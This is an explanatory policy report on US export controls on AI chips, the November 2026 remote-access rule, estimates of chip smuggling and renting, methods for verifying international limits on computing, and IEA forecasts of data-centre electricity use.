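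In one such arrangement, which The Wall Street Journal described in November 2025, the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and installed them in Jakarta for INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, to use. American rules kept these chips out of China, but the deal involved no smuggling and appeared to be legal.

### Four years of controls on shipments

The United States first restricted China's access to advanced chips on 7 October 2022. The controls also covered supercomputers, chipmaking equipment and Americans' work for Chinese chip factories, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022). Nvidia responded by designing chips for China with slower connections, which fell outside the limits. A year later officials replaced the connection-speed test with one based on computing power per area of silicon. They also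 extended licensing to 43 countries to catch goods passing through third parties, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

The 2023 rules also required a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in guidance that this covered a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore (summarised in Greenberg Traurig, 2026). It was unclear whether the requirement also covered a Singaporean company that rented chips to a Chinese one. The Bureau had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Many companies relied on that advice.

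In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, most other countries faced quotas, and countries under American arms embargoes were shut out. The quotas would have limited renting indirectly, because a country with few chips has few to rent out. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

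Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which industry and several allies had opposed, and would replace it "in the future", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, the January 2026 policy that opened a path for H200 sales to China set two conditions affecting use. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, and the buyer had to screen out unauthorised remote users, according to the Federal Register. Officials thus wrote a remote-access condition for data centres in China before they wrote a general one for data centres in Malaysia.

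### The rule of 16 November 2026

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It formally rescinds the diffusion rule and adds a worldwide control on data centres. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests a dispute with the Commerce Department, the Bureau's parent.

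A supplier that wants to sell Nvidia servers to a data centre in Norway now has to find out who will use them. It needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from certain countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists these as 24 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever its office is.

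The supplier also has to consider whom the data centre's customers serve. If a Norwegian start-up rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese bank, or supplies one to it, the computing counts towards the threshold. If the data centre refuses to explain how it checks its customers, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between buildings, because it applies across "linked data centres", sites whose operators share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as one system. If the Norwegian operator takes on a large Chinese customer a year after the chips arrive, the Bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs its own licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to an owner who had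 no part in the original sale.

Operators that already have such customers must have a licence, not just a pending application, by 17 February 2027, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The Bureau will judge applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal. The rule could therefore end most Chinese renting or allow much of it under licence, depending on how officials decide.

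Operators need no licence for chips that only run a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that picks the next video on a social network. The exemption is hard to police because the same chips can train a chatbot. Katten points out that the preamble seems to contradict the exemption, because it allows such services to continue for only 90 days without a licence.

A separate rule now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. It applies whoever the final customer is, unless the recipient belongs to a company headquartered in the United States. Suppliers to these exempt recipients must file a monthly report with the product, quantity and total processing performance (TPP), according to the National Law Review (2026). The commerce secretary can add countries to the list,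 and a government that tolerates evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also reports a licence requirement for the Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

The rule has two legal weaknesses. The first is that the Bureau may lack the authority to control computing as a service. WilmerHale doubts that it has this authority, partly because the Bureau had supported a bill to grant it, the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by 22 November. The second is the Bureau's claim that its 2023 wording always covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing. The Bureau urges violators to report themselves, and if its reading is right, the Jakarta deal may have needed a licence all along. *BIS Buys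 a New Toaster* (2026), in the National Law Review, mocks the claim as a discovery that the prohibition had been there unnoticed for years.

Chips that stay in the United States seem to fall outside the rule, because it applies to exports and to changes of use abroad. A Chinese company refused access to chips in Johor could in principle rent them in Virginia, where American authorities could at least monitor what it did with them.

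### How much computing 12 million TPP is

Using the H100's rating of about 15,800 TPP and its maximum power of 700 watts, with Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5 for the rest of the site:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

760 chips × 700 watts × 2.5 ≈ 1.3 megawatts

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the rounder figure of 750 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold for Nvidia's newer chips at about 330, and that threshold implies a rating of roughly 36,000 per chip. The last three rows of the comparisons below use that rating.

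| Site or allocation | Chips | TPP (millions) | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam's subsidised chips in India | 4,096 H100s | 65 | 5 |
| INF Tech's chips in Jakarta | about 2,300 | 83 | 7 |
| Abilene, December 2025 | 100,000 | 3,600 | 300 |
| Full plan for Abu Dhabi | 2.5 million | 90,000 | 7,500 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the diffusion rule would have let companies export small orders more than twice that size without a licence. But it is well chosen if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training leading models abroad. At half their top 8-bit speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations needed to train such a model. They would need about 15 days to reach the 10^24 ceiling in the proposed treaty on superintelligence.

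The threshold does less to stop a Chinese company from running a finished model. At Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 watt-hours per short question, a site that draws 1.3 megawatts could answer about 50 million a day. A company could rent that much from each of several unconnected operators, because questions, unlike a training run, are easy to divide among distant sites. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the text also does not clearly settle whether an operator must add up the computing it sells to separate Chinese customers. If it must, 20 small companies with 40 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit.

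### Counting smuggled and rented chips

Nobody keeps a register of smuggled chips, so each estimate depends on the evidence available to whoever made it. Prosecutors have the strongest evidence, though it covers the fewest chips. In December 2025 federal prosecutors in Texas described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that would be some 5,000 chips. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew of the deals. That would be perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 chips, depending on how much of the price went on servers and black-market premiums.

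Researchers at the Center for a New American Security used public reports to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. That many chips would be enough for a very large training site if one company had them all, so smuggling on this scale could matter a great deal to one laboratory. It might not change the national balance much, because 140,000 chips is only about 5% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to China from all sources.

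The evidence on renting comes mainly from trade figures. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as American controls tightened, well above what their economies would suggest. This is consistent with Chinese demand moving to nearby countries, but customs figures record only where a chip arrives, not whether it then serves a Chinese developer, serves a local bank or is repackaged and re-exported.

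Another approach is to start with ChinaTalk's total and subtract the chips that Chinese companies own, which Epoch AI estimates at about 1 million H100-equivalents. That leaves 1.8 million to be smuggled or rented, but ChinaTalk's figure is so uncertain that the true difference might be close to zero. Rented chips are unlikely to make up most of the difference. At 1.75 kilowatts each, 1.8 million H100s would draw about 3,150 megawatts, roughly 15 times what Abilene had in December 2025, and foreign utilities would have noticed that much demand.

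The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that became one of Nvidia's largest buyers in Southeast Asia, shows how hard it is to tell remote access from smuggling. Some American officials reportedly wanted to blacklist the company, and VOA describes disagreement within the administration over how to treat it. If its chips stayed in data centres and served Chinese customers remotely, the business may have been legal until November. If the chips went on to China, it was smuggling. An inspector could tell which had happened by counting the machines, but not by reading invoices.

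### China's own chips

Export controls are also less effective if China can make the chips it cannot buy. Epoch AI's figures imply that the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. The Chinese average also includes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China, so it is an imperfect measure of how powerful Huawei's chips are.

Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had roughly 80% of the H100's peak speed and was harder to program, but the larger problem was how few Huawei could make. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. If they were all 910Cs, they would equal about 160,000 H100s, around 3% of Google's holdings at the end of the year. Kessler had a reason to stress the success of his controls, and Chinese output has since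 grown. China still cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and restrictions on high-speed memory limit how many finished chips it can assemble.

Some chips considered Chinese also came from Taiwan. In 2024 analysts took apart an Ascend processor and found silicon made by TSMC, apparently for an intermediary. The November rule is meant to make such orders harder to place. A manufacturer must presume that an advanced logic chip is for a data centre, and the Bureau has removed two of the ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer is from China or another listed country.

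American officials evidently take Huawei's chips seriously as exports. On the day they shelved the diffusion rule, they warned that using some Ascend chips could violate American law. Huawei can now make a stronger case to buyers in countries that need a licence for Nvidia's products, if it has chips to spare.

### What China, the host countries and industry said

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the latter meaning that Washington was enforcing its own law in other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States went ahead, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*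 (2026). In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed the rule on American domestic politics and rivalry between government departments.

Some Americans also thought the timing was political. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, linked the rule to the controversy over Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the previous week and has since returned. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule because it closed loopholes that China had "been exploiting for years".

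The week before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia has also required a permit to re-export American AI chips since July 2025. Both measures should help Malaysian companies get licences, because the Bureau will consider how well each country controls exports and cooperates on enforcement. Singapore can cite a 2025 case, worth about $390 million, in which its prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia.

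The five governments have a reason to resent the exemption for American companies. Amazon, unlike a Malaysian competitor, can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence. This helps American hyperscalers and works against countries that want to own their computing. It is also hard to reconcile with Pax Silica. Singapore and Israel signed its San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. A day later, Singapore was on the list of diversion risks, and Israeli designers of advanced chips learned that they could not use one of the two routes to approval, as Holland & Knight reports.

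Lawyers for the industry complain mainly about paperwork and vague terms. Operators must work out how much TPP each customer can reach across connected sites, and the Bureau does not define the "significant volume" of computing that triggers the February deadline. Katten advises data centres to write contracts that ban resale to listed companies and reserve the right to audit customers. Some operators will probably find it cheaper to turn Chinese customers away, so the rule could reduce even rentals that fall below the threshold. Companies can send the Bureau comments until 19 January 2027, but must comply in the meantime.

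### The threatened tax on data centres abroad

On 20 November, four days after the Bureau released the rule, President Trump told reporters that American companies building data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax" because "China will take all of them". He admitted that he had not told his officials, according to Mollman (2026) in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*. He also said that a planned data centre in Finland would not go ahead, which Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* identifies as part of a Google investment worth about $15 billion.

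Trump named no rate, date or law for the tax. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) explains why the usual substitutes are poorly suited. A tariff applies to imports, so it would not cover a building in Finland. In 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the emergency-powers law he had used for tariffs does not authorise them. Congress could pass a tax, but Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. Trump's most practical power is probably export licensing, since officials could refuse to let American companies take chips abroad. But the rule his administration had just issued exempts those companies from the licence requirement in five countries.

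The tax would add little to efforts to keep computing power from China, because the new rule already covers data centres that American companies run abroad, and Google would remain subject to American law in Finland. If Google stayed at home, a foreign company could build on the same site, and Washington would have less influence over that company than over Google.

A tax could still change where companies build. In the Carnegie model, a site in the Emirates is worth about $350 million more than an American one, so a tax above that would erase the advantage. But building in the United States faces local opposition. Voters favoured limits on data centres in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures decided by 20 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Trump urged communities to bargain instead: "Make them pay you, make them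 pay your community, but don’t shut them off", quoted in Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*.

Other governments had to respond to a threat that was not yet policy. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, argued that the United States would be vulnerable if all its infrastructure were in one place, and said Australia still wanted the investment. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, said that if one press conference could cast doubt on the country's supply of AI, "we don't have sovereignty. We have a lease." In India, the threat made nearly $160 billion of planned data-centre investment uncertain, according to Outlook India's *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat*. On 27 November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still considered it unclear how the president's remarks might become policy.

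### Evidence that would settle the question

China's lag in AI appears shorter than its shortage of computing power would predict. China has about a seventh of the computing power in the United States. Research cited by Scher and colleagues suggests that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of the compute should reach the same ability about 21 months later, but Scher and colleagues put the actual Chinese lag at about six months. The comparison is crude, because no American company has the whole country's chips and most chips serve users instead of training models. Still, something seems to be closing the gap. It could be rented or smuggled chips, methods copied from published work and rival models, or a decision to concentrate scarce chips on a few projects. Of these, tighter chip controls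 would reduce only the use of rented or smuggled chips.

Licence applications under the new rule should give American officials their first systematic record of how much computing Chinese companies rent. Even totals by country, published without company names, would replace most of the guesswork based on trade figures. Malaysia's disclosures could help detect smuggling. If its data centres had imported 100,000 H100s, the chips would draw about 175 megawatts at full use. Much lower power use would mean that the chips were idle, still in their crates or no longer in Malaysia.

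The strongest test will be how Chinese developers fare after 17 February 2027. If the Bureau refuses most licences and their new models fall further behind, rented chips mattered and controlling them worked. If the models keep pace, developers may be evading the controls, the controls may target the wrong thing, or Chinese factories may have made up the loss. Judging the result will therefore require a reliable count of the AI chips Huawei and its competitors are making.

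## Whether limits on computing can be verified across borders

A reliable count of China's chips would help in assessing American export controls, and an agreement to limit computing could not work without one. To verify that each party is keeping such an agreement, an inspector would have to establish how many AI chips exist, where they are and what they are being used for. Each question needs its own methods, because even a perfect count of the chips would not show what anyone was running on them.

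### How many chips exist

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number there and track the chip through testing, packaging and delivery. They could also check a factory's production figures against its purchases of high-speed memory, which only three companies make.

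Chips that companies have already sold are harder to count, because nobody kept a central record of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers have produced 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which Epoch AI could match 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is ten times as many as the Abilene site had in December 2025, though they are unlikely to all be in one place.

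A registry would keep the count up to date. Owners would report each chip, its location and any sale, and inspectors would compare the total with factory output, minus scrapped chips. The records would have to be very accurate, because a 1% error in a count of 20.2 million is about 200,000 chips.

### Where the chips are

At a declared site, inspectors can check a random sample of serial numbers. If 5% of the chips are missing, 60 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, because the chance that all 60 are present is 0.95^60, or about 5%. If only 1% are missing, about 300 checks give the same chance of detection. The number of checks needed is almost the same for a site of 10,000 chips as for one of 100,000, so larger sites take little extra work to sample. Sampling works only if the operator cannot predict which chips the inspectors will choose.

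Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate on-site inspection as established and highly effective, but expensive. Inspection can also fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that they had shown inspectors non-working replicas. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the machines run. They also propose a cheaper check, in which an official picks a chip at random and its owner has a day or two to send it to the nearest American embassy. Under a treaty with China, the chips would have to go to a more neutral location.

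Chips can also help to prove their own location. Many contain a secret key, so a server at a known place can send a chip a coded message that no other chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals in fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. This check can distinguish Malaysia from Germany, but not Malaysia from Singapore. It doesn't work on chips stored in a warehouse or on a ship, because a chip must be switched on and connected to reply.

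Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari, citing the same earlier study, puts the total at less than $1 million over several years. Even the highest figure would buy only about 400 H100 chips.

The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress has not yet passed, would give the Commerce Department a year to make exporters secure advanced chips against diversion. The department could choose among several methods, including timed signals and on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits when they should be random or at very short notice. The industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's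 staff had privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that Nvidia said at the end of November it would make some foreign cloud companies use its own tracking technology. Days later, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

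A tracking system that Nvidia runs for the US government would not work as treaty verification, because both sides would have to trust its servers and cryptographic keys. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in a chip designed for the Chinese market. A treaty would also require Huawei's chips to have the same equipment as Nvidia's.

None of these methods finds an undeclared site. To find one, governments would use satellite images, electricity records, informants and spies. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter, because smelters already have the heavy power lines that a secret data centre would need. The table shows what is visible from outside each site, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's account and about 1,000 watts per chip. It also shows how long each site would need to reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the draft superintelligence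 agreement and the 10^26 FLOP of a leading training run, assuming, as before, that training uses half of an H100's top speed.

| Site | What is visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s (100 MW) | Very large cooling plant and power lines | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 H100s (10 MW) | Cooling plant too large for the building | 28 hours | 4 months |
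| 1,000 H100s (1 MW) | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 H100s (0.1 MW) | Nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 32 years |

Satellites seem unable to reliably detect data centres below about 10 megawatts. In one test, software that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above that size and missed all four below it. The sample was small and intelligence agencies can probably do better, but nobody was trying to hide the sites in the test. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

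### A declared site of 100 megawatts

Suppose a government declares a site that draws 100 megawatts and holds 57,000 H100s. This agrees with Epoch AI's rule of thumb, which works out at 1,750 watts per H100:

100,000,000 watts ÷ 1,750 watts ≈ 57,000 chips

Other sources allow less power per chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, or 1,300 watts each. At that rate, the site could hold 77,000 chips. At Koopmanschap and Barten's 1,000 watts, it could hold 100,000. An inspector with only the electricity bill could not rule out 20,000 undeclared chips, or perhaps even 43,000.

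A visit would narrow this range. By measuring the power that goes to servers separately from the power for cooling, the inspector could work out how much power the building actually uses per chip. If it were 1,300 watts, the declared chips would account for at most 74 megawatts, and the operator would have to explain the other 26. If an error of 5% remained after the operator's explanations, those five megawatts could run about 3,800 hidden chips. These would need ten months to train a leading model but only three days to reach the ceiling in the draft agreement. The measurement could therefore be nearly useless for verifying a low limit, even if it were good enough for a high one.

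The inspector also needs to know the type of chip. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, so chips two years newer than declared would do roughly 2.6 times as much work on the same electricity. Counting the chips on site would be better. At eight chips to a server, 57,000 H100s fill about 7,100 servers, which a small team could count in a few days.

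### What the chips are doing

If an agreement allows some uses of chips and forbids others, inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. One approach is to account for the chips' time. Running all year, the 57,000 chips would supply about 500 million chip-hours. A leading training run takes about 28 million, or 5.6% of that. To rule out one secret run a year, inspectors would have to confirm how more than 94% of those chip-hours were used.

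An operator could prove what a chip did by letting an inspector have part of the work repeated. During training, the operator would save copies of the model at intervals and log the data used between them. The inspector would pick a stretch at random, and a separate computer would repeat it from one saved copy and compare the result with the next saved copy. If this computer reported only whether the two matched, the inspector would learn nothing else about the model. But both governments would have to trust the computer with code and models that may be among their most valuable secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

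A sealed processor beside each AI chip could do some of this checking on site. It could count operations or compare the chip's memory with the operator's log, and its casing would disable the chip if someone forced the casing open. Engineers could fit such devices to existing chips, but they have not yet built one that both sides could trust to withstand a determined state.

Limits on the links between chips would require much less access to secrets. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than a chatbot sends in its text answers. Inspectors could therefore divide a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside, and watch the cabling with cameras. The operator could still run text chatbots, though video would suffer. One group of 128 H100s would need about 25 years to train a leading model. But it could reach 10^24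 FLOP in three months without any outside connection, so this method too is better suited to a high limit.

Inspectors could also record the data that enters and leaves a site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes doing this at the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The records would provide raw evidence for later checks, and the two sides would not have to agree on a processor they both trust.

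A power meter is simpler still, and the operator does not control it. In April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had published error rates for detecting AI training from power use. In October Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) published some in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Training alternates about once a second between heavy calculation and communication, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In simulations, their software recognised at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings when the operator was not hiding them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. At that rate, an honest site would still set off about three false alarms a day. With a stricter test over a whole day, the software caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise tested, and false alarms fell to 0.1%. Operators using that disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much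 computing to get an equally good model. These results come from a mathematical model of a data centre, and other loads with a similar rhythm can fool the software.

Measuring the amount of computing is much harder. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that energy per operation varied about 25-fold across different calculations on an Nvidia A100, an older chip. The same electricity use can therefore reflect very different amounts of work. In the worst case, a meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity at its declared settings. The most extensive extra checks, which included repeating the declared work, reduced that figure to 5.9%. If the same percentage held at the 100-megawatt site, it would leave room for about one leading training run a year.

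### How three surveys grade the methods

Three surveys judge these methods by different standards. Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each method would take to design and put in place. Ansari sorts 20 methods into four classes: currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and speculative. Koopmanschap and Barten examine the size of site at which each method stops working. The table compares Scher and Thiergart's estimates with Ansari's classes.

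| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting sites and counting chips | Under 1 year | Currently deployable |
| Registry of chips and owners | Under 1 year | Near-term |
| Location checks by timed signal | 2 to 4 years | Near-term in software; research needed for strong security |
| Limits on links between chips | Possible with small changes to existing equipment | Near-term with outside equipment; speculative inside chips |
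| Sealed processors that monitor chips | 2 to 5 years | Research needed |
| Repeating or proving training runs | Needs a computer both sides trust | Research needed |

Scher and Thiergart and Ansari all find that human inspectors and cameras are ready to use but secure electronics are not. Ansari expects the advanced methods to take six to eight years or more to become common, because companies must first develop them and then replace the chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart give shorter estimates, partly because they assume political will as strong as America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of these estimates.

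The disagreement over location checks is mostly about whom they must stop. Avellar and Grunewald, who think companies could introduce the checks in about a year, are concerned with smugglers. Scher and Thiergart consider a government that owns the chips, can take them apart and will spend billions to cheat. Researchers disagree more directly about limiting the links between chips. Scher and Thiergart consider such limits one of the best options if an agreement comes soon. Ansari doubts the limits will last, because start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents.

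Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of declared sites and tracking of new chips to work even for small sites, and expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Most of the eight proposals they compare focus on sites that inspectors already know about. Their confidence about declared sites depends on inspectors being able to have the power cut if they cannot tell what the chips are doing. That would enforce a limit, but few governments would sign an agreement if they expected to have to switch off their data centres to prove compliance. Scher and Thiergart are probably right that checking how chips are used is also a serious problem for an agreement that keeps most of them running.

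### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Supporters of verification often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors keep accounts of declared material, visit sites, seal containers and leave cameras running. A chip registry with inspections would work much the same way.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because inspectors can count them individually. A large reprocessing plant can separate eight tonnes of plutonium a year, mostly in liquids and powders, so a measurement error of 1% is 80 kilograms. The IAEA estimates that eight kilograms may be enough for a bomb. But plutonium is radioactive, and inspectors can find traces of it years later by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Chips leave no such traces when moved, and customs officers cannot detect them with radiation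 monitors.

An agency the size of the IAEA, which covers about 1,300 facilities and other locations, could cover the world's data centres above 10 megawatts, but not all those above 0.1 megawatts. A 2023 study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, including those not used for AI, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

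The comparison with nuclear inspections is weakest on secrecy. An IAEA inspector can weigh uranium without learning how to design a reactor or a bomb. In AI the forbidden activity is a calculation, and the most direct way to check it is to inspect the code, data and model, which are what companies and governments most want to protect. A finished model is also easy to copy, so finding a violation afterwards may not undo it.

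Before 1991, the IAEA concentrated on the sites that countries had declared, and it missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It has since drawn on a much wider range of information about each country. AI inspectors would also be tempted to spend their time where they already had access.

### The chips nobody declares

Sceptics argue that verification mainly burdens those who comply. A government that wanted to cheat would use an undeclared site, and 10,000 H100 chips could train a leading model in four months. Ansari cites Milton Mueller, an American scholar of internet governance, who regards AI computing as "just distributed computing" and thinks nobody could control it without controlling computer networks in general.

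Supporters reply that a limit can work without catching everyone. Scher and Thiergart want to make a forbidden training run at least 100 times slower. Forcing a cheat to use 1,000 chips instead of 100,000 would do that, stretching a 12-day run to three years. A secret project would also need engineers, any of whom might talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes that checks on how computing is used cannot reach small secret sites, but the checks would still stop a cheat from using the largest machines to apply what it learned at those sites.

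This is a good answer for a high limit in the next few years, but it weakens with time because the computing needed for a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. After six years, the low end of Ansari's estimate for the advanced methods, it would have fallen by a factor of 729 (3^6). What now takes 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.4 × 10^23, and the 100 chips in a shipping container could do it in 16 days. Inspectors could not find every such container, so they would have to stop the chips from getting there. The longer governments wait to track new chips from the factory, the more untracked chips inspectors will have to look for.

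## Whether electricity sets the limit, and what talks can do about it

An agreement to limit computing would matter less if the power supply were already limiting it. Elon Musk and other executives have warned of a power shortage. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in November 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked buildings with power. Governments judge such claims mostly with figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises 32 member countries and works with 13 others, including China, India and Kenya.

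### The forecast for 2030

*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), the agency's main report on the subject that year, estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. It projects that they will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3%, with the United States and China accounting for 79% of the growth.

| Region | 2025 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Share of growth |
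|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 224 | 426 | 44% |
| China | 117 | 277 | 35% |
| Europe | 72 | 114 | 9% |
| Africa | 1.6 | 2.9 | 0.3% |
| Rest of the world | 70 | 125 | 12% |

Data centres account for less than a tenth of the expected growth in the world's electricity use, but nearly half of the growth expected in the United States. IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that US use will rise by more than 420 terawatt-hours over five years, with data centres adding 202 terawatt-hours of that.

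Renewables would supply about 360 terawatt-hours of the data centres' electricity in 2030, gas about 340 and nuclear power nearly 120. Coal would provide around a fifth of the total. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, says that American data centres will get about 60% of their power from gas, Chinese ones about half from coal, and those in the European Union about 70% from renewables. The agency expects emissions from powering data centres to rise by 70% by 2030.

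### How the agency makes the forecast

The agency counts machines. Its analysts take forecasts of server shipments from market research firms and estimate how much power each server draws. A server uses some power even when idle, and more as it works harder. Suppose one draws 2 kilowatts when idle and 10 at full load, and its owner uses 60% of its capacity:

(10 − 2) × 0.6 + 2 = 6.8 kilowatts

The analysts add storage and network equipment, then multiply the total by a ratio that accounts for cooling and power losses. They expect the world average ratio to improve from 1.38 today to 1.29 by 2030. At 1.29, the example server would account for about 77,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Equipment worldwide would use 732 terawatt-hours in 2030 before cooling and power losses, so the better ratio would reduce the total from about 1,010 terawatt-hours to about 944.

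Counting servers is safer than adding up announced projects, many of which will never be built. But the forecast is then only as good as the industry's own sales projections. The national figures are weaker than the world total because the analysts allocate servers to countries partly by market revenue and project databases. They forecast 0.7 gigawatts of data centres for the whole Middle East in 2030, less than the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. Spencer and Singh acknowledge that a single huge project can change the outlook for such a region.

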